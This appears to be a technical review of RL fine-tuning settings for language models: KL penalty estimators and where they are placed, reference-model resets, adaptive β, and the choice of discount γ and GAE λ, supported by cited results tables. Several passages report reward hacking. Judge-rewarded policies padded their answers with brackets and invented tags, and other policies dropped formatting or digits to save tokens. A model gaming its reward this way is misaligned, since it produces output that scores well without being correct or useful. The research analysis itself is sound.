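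Ordinary PPO worked best at β = 0.2 and produced gibberish at 0.01, the value at which SALSA worked best. Both methods optimised the same kind of reward, so a difference in reward scale is unlikely to explain the twentyfold gap. Chegini and colleagues argue that good models lie all along the line between the two fine-tuned ones, so a policy near the middle can move further before its text degrades. Before any RL, the average reward of the blended models did peak at the midpoint. Using the second fine-tuned model alone as the reference gave a win rate of only 43 per cent against PPO, and penalising the divergence from each model separately did not beat PPO either. The benefit therefore seems to come from averaging the weights, not from having a second reference.

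SALSA's gains over PPO were modest. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge and ties counted as half a win, it scored between 50.7 and 57.2 per cent across three models and three benchmarks. Some of these results could be chance, such as the 29 wins, 21 losses and 110 ties with Llama2-7B on MT-Bench. The same model's 102 wins and 62 losses on Arena-Hard are more convincing. PPO was also a weak baseline, since it scored only 50 to 54 per cent against the SFT models it started from.

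SALSA failed in an unusual way when β was high, as its responses shrank towards zero length. This was probably because the policy incurred a KL penalty from the start and could reduce it by writing less, since an empty response has no tokens and therefore no divergence. A SALSA policy starts some distance from its reference, whereas an ordinary PPO policy starts out identical to its reference and incurs no penalty at first.

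### Moving the reference during training

The current policy can also periodically replace the reference model during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) addresses the problem that a reward model trained on the SFT model's responses becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from them. The method pauses after every 100,000 training samples to retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to generate. The current policy then becomes the new reference, because the retrained reward model should be most accurate near it.

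They tested parts of the method separately on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, using a larger reward model as the gold standard.

| Variant | Win rate against reference summaries | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with critic and optimiser state reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
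| Full method, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the reference model gained 7.9 points without any change to the reward model, which is most of the two-stage method's gain. The remaining 1.1 points could be noise, because each row is a single run and PPO's win rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

Moving the reference loosens the constraint, so a lower β might do the same job. If each round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by exp(*r*/β), and after *k* rounds

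$$
\pi_k(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)
$$

One round with a coefficient of β/*k* would give the same policy as *k* rounds at β. In the earlier example, response B has a probability of 10 per cent under the reference model and scores 1, while A scores 0. With β at 1, B's probability rises to 23.2 per cent after one round, 45.1 per cent after two and 69.1 per cent after three. One round with β at 1/3 would also give 69.1 per cent.

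Ackermann and colleagues found that tuning β improved PPO, but PPO still performed worse than their full method. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference model, because the full method also retrains the reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* isolates it better, using GRPO with a fixed reward model and usually resetting the reference to the current policy every 200 steps. On the same summarisation task, resets raised the win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, from 68.5 to 76.4 per cent for a 2.8-billion Pythia model, and from 54.1 to 70.2 per cent for a 0.5-billion Qwen model. A 1.5-billion Qwen model gained nothing (82.5 against 82.0 per cent).

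For the smaller Pythia model, the researchers searched β values of 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. They compared a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3, which should match after five rounds according to the formula. The proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was markedly higher with resets. The researchers also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/*i* in round *i*. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

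The formula describes only where training would end, so the difference must come from how training gets there. After each reset, the gradient was large while the reward climbed, then shrank once the reward levelled off. The reward model's errors on the policy's responses shrank at the same time. The paper's interpretation is that the policy settles where small changes in its parameters barely alter the reward, and that reward models are more accurate in such places. A reset then keeps the policy close to that point, whereas a weaker penalty lets it drift away. This suggests resetting well after the reward has stopped rising, which takes many more gradient steps.

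Resets were less reliable on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. With GPT-4.1 Nano as judge, they scored half a point higher than a fixed reference at 0.5 billion parameters, half a point lower at 1.5 billion and 3.6 points lower at 3 billion. When the researchers repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, resets beat the fixed reference in one of three runs. Resetting the reference in DPO made little difference even on summarisation. The large gains may therefore depend on the task and reward model.

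### Adjusting β to hold a target divergence

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a controller that adjusts β to keep the policy at a chosen divergence from the reference. After each batch, the controller computes the relative error between the measured divergence and the target, limits it to 20 per cent in either direction, and changes β in proportion:

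$$
e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)
$$

Suppose the target is 6 nats, β is 0.05 and the measured divergence is 9 nats. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent to 0.051. A measurement of 6.6 nats would give an error of 0.1 and a new β of 0.0505. β can change by at most 2 per cent per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The cap prevents one noisy batch from changing β much, but it also makes the controller slow to respond when the policy drifts fast.

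The controller can also correct for the reward's scale. If someone multiplies every score by ten, the controller can raise β tenfold to match in about 116 updates. A target divergence relates more directly to over-optimisation than β does, since Gao and colleagues found that gold reward followed the same curve against divergence in their runs, whatever the value of β.

The target still needs tuning, and a target that suits one reward model may be too loose for another. The target also usually applies to the whole response, so if responses double in length, it allows only half as much drift per token. At the start of training, the policy's divergence is zero, so the controller lowers β by 2 per cent at every update until the divergence comes within 20 per cent of the target. After 50 such updates, β is down to 36 per cent of its initial value. The penalty is therefore weakest just as the policy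 reaches the target, and the policy may overshoot.

When a controller adjusts β during training, the initial value mainly affects the early part of a long run. Chegini and colleagues describe both 0.2 and 0.01 as initial coefficients, which suggests that β may have changed during their runs. If so, the twentyfold difference applies to the starting values, and the final values may have been closer together or further apart. Reports of adaptive runs should therefore give the target and the final β as well as the initial one.

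### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

The KL penalty can produce different gradients when it is in the reward, as in classic PPO, than when it is in the loss, as in GRPO, even if β and the measured divergence are the same.

The KL divergence is an average over responses sampled from the policy. Changing the policy changes both the log-probability ratio of each response and how often that response appears, and a correct gradient includes both effects. When the penalty is in the loss, differentiating the estimate on the sampled tokens captures only the change in the ratios, because automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling. Putting the penalty in the reward instead treats the estimate as a constant, so the gradient makes heavily penalised responses less likely but omits the change in the ratios.

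For the plain log-probability ratio, the first effect averages out to zero. The ratio therefore gives the correct gradient when placed in the reward, but on average gives no penalty when placed in the loss. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) point out the error of placing it in the loss in published code and pseudocode. In their small simulations, a policy that should have moved towards the reference drifted away from it.

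Whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss also affects whether it accounts for a token's effect on later tokens. A token that leads the policy into unusual text causes divergence at later tokens. If the penalty is in the reward, the return carries those later penalties back to the token that caused them. A penalty in the loss usually acts on each token separately and misses this effect. Tang and Munos show that it therefore gives at best part of the gradient of the whole response's KL divergence.

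### The three common estimators

Calculating the exact divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate it from the sampled tokens. Let ℓ be the log-probability ratio of a token, log π_θ − log π_ref. The three common estimators are

$$
k_1=\ell,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\,\ell^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-\ell}-1+\ell
$$

The first estimator, *k*₁, is the log-ratio itself and averages to the true divergence, but it is noisy and often negative for a single token. The second, *k*₂, is never negative and is usually less noisy, but its average is slightly wrong. The third, *k*₃, is never negative, has the right average and usually varies less than *k*₁. *SeRL* (2025) notes that GRPO uses *k*₃ in the loss, whereas REINFORCE++ and RLOO, which also lack a critic, use *k*₁ in the reward.

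A small example shows how much the gradients differ. Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy has moved to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The true divergence is 0.193 nats, and its gradient with respect to the log-odds of A is 0.222. A positive gradient pushes the policy back towards the reference and a negative one pushes it away.

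| | k₁ | k₂ | k₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value when the policy samples A | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| Value when the policy samples B | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Average value (true: 0.193) | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |
| Average gradient in the loss (true: 0.222) | 0 | 0.222 | 0.300 |
| Average gradient in the reward (true: 0.222) | 0.222 | −0.049 | −0.078 |

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same pattern for penalties in the loss, in which *k*₁ gives the right KL value but the wrong gradient, and *k*₂ does the reverse. The KL chart can therefore be accurate even if the penalty is not working as intended.

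In this example, putting *k*₃ in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference. The policy now writes B less often than the reference does, so the penalty should make B more likely. But *k*₃ is positive for departures in either direction and is largest for B, so the policy learns to avoid B even more. With *k*₁, B earns a bonus instead.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested *k*₁ and *k*₃ in both the reward and the loss, using RL with verifiable rewards. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With *k*₃ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With *k*₁ in the loss, training became unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at three of the four for Llama. In the loss, *k*₁ contributes zero to the update on average, but it still adds noise, which a larger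 β amplifies.

The two remaining combinations, *k*₁ in the reward and *k*₃ in the loss, trained stably, and *k*₁ in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions outside the training subject. For Llama, the figures were 16 and 4 per cent. Comparing the two combinations at equal β does not show how much of the gap comes from a better gradient and how much from a difference in penalty strength. Both scored better at lower β, so tuning β separately for each might narrow the gap.

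In the loss, *k*₃ is stable because it still pulls the policy towards the reference. Tang and Munos show that its gradient belongs to the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy. When the policy is close to the reference, the difference is negligible. If the policy in the example had moved only to 0.55, the gradients would be 0.0497 and 0.0500. Further away, the reversed penalty leads to a different optimal policy:

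$$
\pi^*_{\mathrm{rev}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{c-r(x,y)}
$$

where *c* is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the response pair with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and scores of 0 and 1, the optimal share of B is as follows.

| β | Intended penalty | Reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 31.6% |
| 0.3 | 75.7% | 74.1% |
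| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91.1% |

At β = 0.1, the worse response keeps a share of 0.04 per cent under the intended penalty and 8.9 per cent under the reversed one. The reversed penalty is looser at β = 1 but tighter at β = 0.1, so no single conversion factor relates the two. The example treats each response as a single choice. For responses of many tokens, the usual token-by-token loss does not exactly match either divergence.

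*What Broke & Why* (2026) sensibly recommends putting *k*₁ in the reward and reporting both the estimator and its position. But its claim that *k*₃ in the loss barely restrains the policy is too strong, and would fit *k*₁ in the loss much better. In the two-token example, the *k*₃ gradient is stronger than the true one, and Shah and colleagues found that raising β with *k*₃ lowered performance, as expected if the penalty restrains the policy. The paper also treats *k*₁ in the reward as equivalent to *k*₂ in the loss, which is correct for a single choice but not for token-by-token losses, because they miss the effects on later tokens.

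All these results assume that the current policy generated the responses. This is no longer true after the first gradient step on a batch, and every combination then becomes biased unless the training code corrects for the mismatch. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that the mismatch generally affects *k*₂ in the loss less than *k*₁ or *k*₃, and proposes a hybrid that has the value of *k*₃ but the gradient of *k*₂. Experiments in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also favour *k*₂ for diffusion language models, which refine a whole response in several passes instead of generating it token by token. With *k*₁ in the loss, the estimated divergence became strongly negative, which a true divergence cannot be, and the gradients grew uncontrollably, while training with *k*₂ remained smooth.

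### When training can do without a penalty

Several recent recipes for RL with verifiable rewards drop the KL penalty by setting β to zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) do so in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced a simplified GRPO called Dr. GRPO. They cite the accuracy of a rule-based check and the memory and computation saved by not running a reference model. DAPO also omits the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among large models trained without the penalty, and reports that Kimi K2's developers kept it for stability.

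The saving applies equally to RLHF, but the argument from accuracy does not. The same paper compared training with and without a penalty under three sources of reward: a learned reward model, a small language model that graded answers against the correct solution, and a fixed rule. It reports win rates on AlpacaFarm for the learned reward model and accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for the other two.

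| Source of reward | Policy size (billion parameters) | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5 | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5 | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3 | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
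| Fixed rule | 0.5 | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

With the fixed rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. Its β of 0.05 came from the RLHF experiments without further tuning, so a smaller value might have done less harm. With the learned reward model, omitting the penalty lowered scores by 4 to 9 points. Omitting it had the largest effect with the judge, where the 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5 per cent accuracy to 1.9 per cent. In runs with the smaller policy, responses filled up with brackets and invented tags that raised the judge's score, even though the judge could see the correct answer.

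The AlpacaFarm runs also complicate Gao and colleagues' comparison of the KL penalty to early stopping. The researchers stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, yet the runs without a penalty still did worse. Early stopping can only select a policy that the run has already reached, and the penalty seems to have led these runs to better policies. These runs used GRPO with the penalty in the loss, whereas Gao and colleagues used PPO, so the algorithm may explain the disagreement.

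Gradient regularisation, shown in the last column of the table, can replace the KL penalty. It penalises the size of the policy's gradient, which steers training towards parameter values where small changes barely affect the reward. It doesn't tie the policy to a reference model, and it beat the KL penalty in all seven rows. But the researchers had to tune its strength for the learned reward models, just as they tuned β. They also warn that it could favour a reward model's errors if those errors cover a broad, flat region.

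Regularisation can still help when a fixed rule determines the reward. In the GSM8K runs, the reward combined correctness with points for formatting, and without regularisation the smaller policy concentrated on the formatting. On the harder MATH problems, training without regularisation raised accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions to 15.2 per cent after 250 steps, but this fell to 14.3 per cent by step 1,000 while accuracy on the easiest fifth kept improving. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest fifth reached 16.2 per cent.

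A KL penalty can also stabilize training, even when the reward is exact. Large training systems often generate responses with a policy that is several updates old, to keep hardware busy. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on arithmetic puzzles with verifiable rewards. Training was unstable without a KL penalty, but a β of only 0.005 stabilized it, with either *k*₁ in the reward or *k*₃ in the loss. Outdated samples caused the instability, not a faulty reward, so an RLHF run that generates responses this way may also need a small penalty, even if its reward model is very good.

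## The discount factor and GAE λ

The reward model scores a response at its last token, but the choices that most affected the score may be hundreds of tokens earlier. The discount factor γ and GAE λ both influence how much of the score reaches those early tokens, because GAE weights later prediction errors by powers of γλ. Setting γ below 1 also changes the training objective, while λ changes only how PPO estimates the advantage.

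### How far the final reward reaches

If the only reward for a response of *T* tokens is a final score *r*, the return at its first token is γᵀ⁻¹*r*. The best policy with γ below 1 may therefore differ from the best policy at γ = 1. λ does not appear in the return, so lowering it only makes the advantage estimates less affected by noise in the observed rewards and more biased by the critic's errors.

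The final reward enters the first token's advantage directly with a weight of (γλ)ᵀ⁻¹, which shrinks quickly as responses get longer.

| γλ | Tokens needed to halve the weight | Weight over 200 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens | Over 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.00004 | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² |
| 0.97 | 23 | 0.002 | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.135 | 0.00004 | below 10⁻¹² |
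| 0.999 | 693 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.0003 |
| 0.999888 | 6,188 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 1 | never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ at 1 and λ at the common default of 0.95, almost none of the final score directly reaches the first token of a 200-token response. PPO can still learn at this setting because the critic also passes information back to earlier tokens.

Suppose the first of 200 tokens commits the policy to one of two approaches, each equally likely. The better approach scores 1 in 80 per cent of cases and the worse one in 20 per cent. All other scores are 0, and there is no KL penalty. The average score is 0.5, so the token that opens the better approach should have an advantage of 0.3. The table shows the average advantage that GAE assigns to that token with a critic that predicts perfectly and with one that always predicts the average return across both approaches.

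| γ | λ | Perfect critic | Critic that cannot tell the approaches apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.300 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.300 | 0.00001 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

The perfect critic raises its prediction from 0.5 to 0.8 as soon as the opening token appears. That rise is the first prediction error, which GAE counts in full at any λ. Later errors average zero because a perfect prediction already accounts for everything that tends to follow, so shrinking them with a lower λ does not change the average advantage estimate. For this reason, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) note in *Le Critique* that the policy gradient stays unbiased below λ = 1 if the critic fits perfectly.

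However, even a perfect critic can't undo the discount. At γ = 0.99, it predicts the discounted return, in which the better approach is worth only 0.041 more than average. Rescaling all the advantages would increase this number, but the opening token would still count for much less than tokens near the end.

Lowering λ reduces noise in the advantage estimates. At γ = λ = 1, the opening token of a response that takes the better approach has an estimated advantage of either +0.5 or −0.5, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With the perfect critic and λ = 0, the estimate is always 0.3. A low λ is therefore ideal with a perfect critic but useless with one that cannot distinguish good openings from bad ones. Real critics fall between these extremes and change during training.

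### Why γ is usually 1

In a task that never ends, a discount keeps the sum of future rewards finite. A language model's response always ends, and Yang and colleagues give this as the reason γ is usually set to 1. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, arguing that training must not discount later tokens, because often only the completed response shows whether it is correct. If nearly all the information about quality arrives at the end, a discount shrinks that information most for the earliest tokens.

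Setting γ to 1 does have a theoretical drawback. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, guarantees that an update improves the policy if the new policy stays within a certain distance of the old one. The bound behind this guarantee contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900 at γ = 0.99, about a million at 0.999 and infinite at 1. Li and colleagues prove that the permitted distance shrinks to zero at γ = 1, so the guarantee covers no update. They conclude that the distance has to be tuned, as engineers already do with PPO's clip ratio. They reject starting with a lower γ and raising it towards 1 during training, because all-or-nothing rewards make discounted estimates unstable.

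Learned rewards have an arbitrary zero point, which creates another difficulty when γ is below 1. At γ = 1, adding a constant to every score leaves the best policy unchanged, but at lower values it can change which policy is best. Take two responses of 100 and 200 tokens that both score 2. At γ = 0.99 their returns at the first token are 0.74 and 0.27, so the objective favours the shorter one. If both score −2, the returns are −0.74 and −0.27, and the objective favours the longer one because its penalty is discounted more. Negative scores are not unusual, and every mean in Mukobi and colleagues' sweep of β was below −1.8. A discount can therefore lengthen responses under one reward model and shorten them under another, even if both rank every response identically.

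Discounting also weakens the score relative to the KL penalty. Classic PPO subtracts each token's own penalty immediately, but the score arrives at the end of the response. With γ = 0.99 and 200 tokens, the score is multiplied by 0.135 for the first token. It then counts 7.4 times less against that token's own penalty, as if β had risen from 0.05 to 0.37. A β tuned at γ = 1 may therefore be too high at γ = 0.99.

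### A small test with a learned reward

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, compared γ = 1 with γ = 0.98 under a learned reward, although the preferences behind it did not come from people. For each question, the language model wrote ten answers. The researchers ranked them by the model's confidence, which they measured as the average gap in probability between the two likeliest tokens at each position of the final answer. A reward model learned from these rankings, and PPO then trained the policy against it in the usual way, with λ at 0.95 and β at 0.05.

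A Gemma 2 2B policy reached 87.13 per cent accuracy on GSM8K at γ = 1 and 88.14 per cent at γ = 0.98. On MultiArith, which has easier arithmetic problems, it reached 98.52 and 98.83 per cent respectively. Calibration, meaning how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, barely changed on GSM8K.

The comparison reports neither repeated runs nor any measure of spread. If it used the standard GSM8K test set of 1,319 questions, the gap is about 13 answers, which sampling error alone could produce. The result is weak evidence that 0.98 is better, but it does show that a discount of this size does not always ruin a run. PPO beat DPO at both values of γ, since DPO reached only 84.74 per cent on the same preferences. The model scored 85.57 per cent before this stage, so the apparent gain from PPO was 1.6 points at γ = 1 and 2.6 points at γ = 0.98.

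The choice of λ may explain why γ made so little difference. Over 150 tokens, the direct weight of the final score on the first token is 0.0005 at γ = 1 and 0.00002 at γ = 0.98, so the advantage estimates for early tokens depended almost entirely on the critic in both runs. The rewards also ranged from −1 to 1, so discounting would favour shorter responses when scores are positive and longer ones when they are negative, and these effects could partly cancel.

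### Discounting to shorten reasoning

In RL with verifiable rewards, researchers have used γ below 1 deliberately to make reasoning shorter. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, consider a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer and *L* the average length of the correct responses, then for γ close to 1 the discounted objective is approximately

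$$
J_\gamma(\pi)\approx p\,\bigl(1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr)
$$

As γ approaches 1, the term containing *L* vanishes, so accuracy determines the best policy and length only breaks ties. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, there is a threshold below 1 such that, at every γ between the threshold and 1, the best policy has the shortest correct responses among the most accurate policies.

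The theorem guarantees that a safe range of γ exists, but the threshold may be extremely close to 1. If one policy is right 91 per cent of the time in 218 tokens and another is right 90 per cent of the time in 170 tokens, their expected discounted returns are equal at γ = 0.99977. At 0.999, which looks like a mild discount, the less accurate policy has the higher return, 0.76 against 0.73.

The experiments used GRPO, which has no token-level returns to discount. Ayoub and colleagues instead put the discount into the reward for the whole response:

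$$
R=\gamma^{K}\,r_{\text{correct}}+r_{\text{format}}
$$

Here *K* is the number of tokens between the reasoning tags, and *r*_format rewards the required layout. The objection that discounting leaves early tokens with little of the final reward applies less to GRPO than to PPO, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

GRPO's normalisation makes this discount unexpectedly strong. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards at γ = 1 are equal and provide no signal. At γ = 0.9999, correct answers with 150 and 200 reasoning tokens earn rewards of 0.985 and 0.980. If the program divides by the group's standard deviation, a group of these two has advantages of +1 and −1, the same as at γ = 0.99. The pressure towards brevity is therefore equally strong at any γ below 1 on questions that the policy always answers correctly. The value of γ matters on questions with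 both right and wrong answers, where a heavy discount leaves a long correct answer with little more reward than a wrong one.

| Test | Model | Accuracy at γ = 1 | Accuracy with discount | Tokens at γ = 1 | Tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
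| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Minerva | Phi-4 | 28.46% | 29.85% | 554 | 318 |
| Olympiad | Phi-4 | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

In the GSM8K and MATH rows, which average three training runs with ten evaluations each, responses are 13 to 22 per cent shorter at practically the same accuracy. The Phi-4 rows cover harder tests of mathematics and science. They average five evaluations per model, and their results are less certain. Phi-4 also improved from 51 to 61 per cent on AMC 2023, a school mathematics contest, but that is a gain of only four problems out of 40.

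The discounted runs matched the accuracy of the undiscounted runs partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They tried several values, kept those with training accuracy at least as high as without a discount, and reported the one with the shortest responses. They also gave the discounted runs more samples where necessary, because shorter responses would otherwise have meant less training data. However, they tuned the remaining settings for γ = 1, which favours the undiscounted runs. The results show that a careful search can find a γ that shortens reasoning without reducing accuracy, but not that any γ near 1 will do so. In a separate sweep with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, smaller values of γ kept shortening the responses, but accuracy eventually fell.

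Discounting the whole response instead of only its reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 point. The policy sometimes omitted tags that the checker needed, or saved tokens by dropping zeros from large numbers. An RLHF run that discounts a reward model's score has no checker to catch such omissions, so it would depend on the reward model to penalise them. Ayoub and colleagues also kept a KL penalty towards a reference model that they periodically replaced with the current policy, since a policy that shortens its answers too quickly can learn to stop before it has reasoned.

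### Discounting by turn

The effect of γ also depends on what counts as one step. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on multi-turn tasks and treated each complete response as a single action, so the discount applied once per turn, however many tokens the turn contained. For a 500-token turn, a γ of 0.9 per turn is equivalent to about 0.9998 per token.

In one of their tasks, which had a verifiable reward, the model had to find a hidden number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a method that has no critic and normalises returns over the whole batch. Lower values of γ led to fewer turns. In the examples they give, a policy trained at γ = 0.9 discovered binary search, while one trained at 0.999 repeated an earlier guess and used up its ten attempts. This is plausible because, at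 γ = 0.9, finishing on turn 6 instead of turn 10 raises the discounted final reward from 0.39 to 0.59. At 0.999 it rises only from 0.991 to 0.995, which is easily lost in the noise.

Liu and colleagues give the optimal number of turns as log₂ 50, or about 5.6. Perfect binary search averages 4.9 guesses and never needs more than 6, so a policy that averages 5.6 could still improve. The game also suits discounting unusually well because extra turns add nothing, whereas a longer answer to an open-ended question may contain something useful.

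They point out that GRPO removes this incentive for speed when it treats a whole conversation as one action with an undiscounted reward. Projects that use GRPO this way have instead tuned the maximum number of turns, so that limit, rather than γ, creates the preference for speed. Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.9 for their games and for question answering with a search tool, and γ = 1 for everything else.

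### Separate values of λ for the policy and the critic

λ has two uses in PPO. It determines the advantages that update the policy, and it also determines the targets that the critic learns to predict. Training programs usually use one value for both. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, argue that the two uses call for different values when responses are long.

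One study trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, with a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With ordinary PPO at λ = 0.95, responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) ended at 5.6 per cent, against 35.8 per cent for GRPO. The rule-based reward depended only on the final answer, so it was unlikely to favour short responses by itself.

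Yuan and colleagues attribute part of the failure to how the critic is initialised. RLHF programs commonly initialise it from the reward model, since both output a single number. But a reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. As a critic, it therefore predicts values that are too low near the start and rise as the response nears completion. If it predicts 0.1 at the first token and 0.6 at the last, and the final reward is 0.6, the first token gets an advantage of 0.5 at λ = 1 even if it was an ordinary choice. Plots of the advantages showed this bias towards early tokens, and Yuan and colleagues blame it for the shorter responses. To correct it, they trained the critic for 100 steps on responses from a frozen policy before starting RL.

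They attribute the rest of the failure to λ in the critic's targets. At λ = 1 the target is the observed return, so the critic solves an ordinary regression problem. At λ = 0.95 the target mixes in the critic's own later predictions, and the weight on the final reward fades within a few dozen tokens of the end. If the critic's initial predictions are wrong near the beginning of a long response, they improve only slowly, because the correction has to pass through later predictions that are changing at the same time. They therefore set the critic's λ to 1 and varied only the policy's.

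| λ for the policy (critic's λ = 1) | AIME | GPQA (science questions) | Codeforces (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% | 48.1% | 11.7% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% | 48.7% | 12.8% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% | 48.3% | 11.4% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% | 46.9% | 8.4% |

Raising the policy λ from 0.95 to 0.99 changed the AIME score by less than a point, but raising it from 0.99 to 1 lowered the score by 12.5 points. Scores on the other two tests, which were unlike most of the training problems, varied less. Yuan and colleagues recommend a policy λ of at least 0.95 and below 1. They argue that regression tolerates noisy targets because the noise averages out, while noise in the advantages disturbs the policy directly.

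The evidence for lowering the policy's λ is stronger than the evidence for raising the critic's. In the experiment meant to show the value of separating them, the run without separate values scored 29.4 per cent on AIME and 46.9 per cent on GPQA. The run with both values at 1 has identical scores on these benchmarks, so they are probably the same run, despite a small difference on Codeforces. If so, no run combines a pretrained critic with λ = 0.95 for both uses. The original failed PPO run cannot isolate the effect of the critic's λ, because it also lacked the pretrained critic. The argument about the critic's targets is sound in principle, but their contribution has not been measured.

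Yuan and colleagues also argue that training the critic with a different λ from the policy's adds no bias to the policy update. This is true of the prediction that GAE subtracts as a baseline. But when the policy λ is below 1, GAE also gives later rewards less weight and uses the critic's later predictions to make up the difference. Errors in those predictions bias the update, whichever λ trained the critic.

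### Whether λ below 1 helps on long responses

Venkatraman and colleagues advise against low values of λ in RL for language models because of this bias, and they set λ to 1 for both the policy and the critic in their main experiments. At λ = 1, an inaccurate critic cannot bias the update, but it can add noise that hurts training. On Sudoku puzzles with a verifiable reward, a policy trained with an ordinary critic did worse than one that used the average reward of several attempts as its baseline. When they gave the solved puzzle to the critic but not to the policy, the critic predicted rewards better and the policy beat both alternatives.

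The disagreement with Yuan and colleagues may be due to the quality of the critic. Yuan and colleagues pretrained theirs for 100 steps and found that low values of λ worked well, even though a λ of 0.99 carries almost none of the reward directly across 8,000 tokens. Venkatraman and colleagues used only 20 steps of pretraining and a newly initialised output layer, so replacing rewards with the critic's early predictions would have been riskier. But the projects also differ in model size (32 billion against 4 billion parameters) and in tasks, and neither varied λ and the quality of the critic together.

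Testing only widely spaced values of λ may have exaggerated the dispute. In a separate comparison on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning puzzles with verifiable rewards, Venkatraman and colleagues set the policy's λ to 0.999888 so that the first token of a sequence of the maximum length, 8,192 tokens, would still receive about 40 per cent of the final reward directly. This setting earned clearly higher rewards than λ = 1, both with an ordinary critic and with one that could see the correct answer. The size of the benefit is uncertain because they averaged only two runs per setting and tested one model on one group of tasks.

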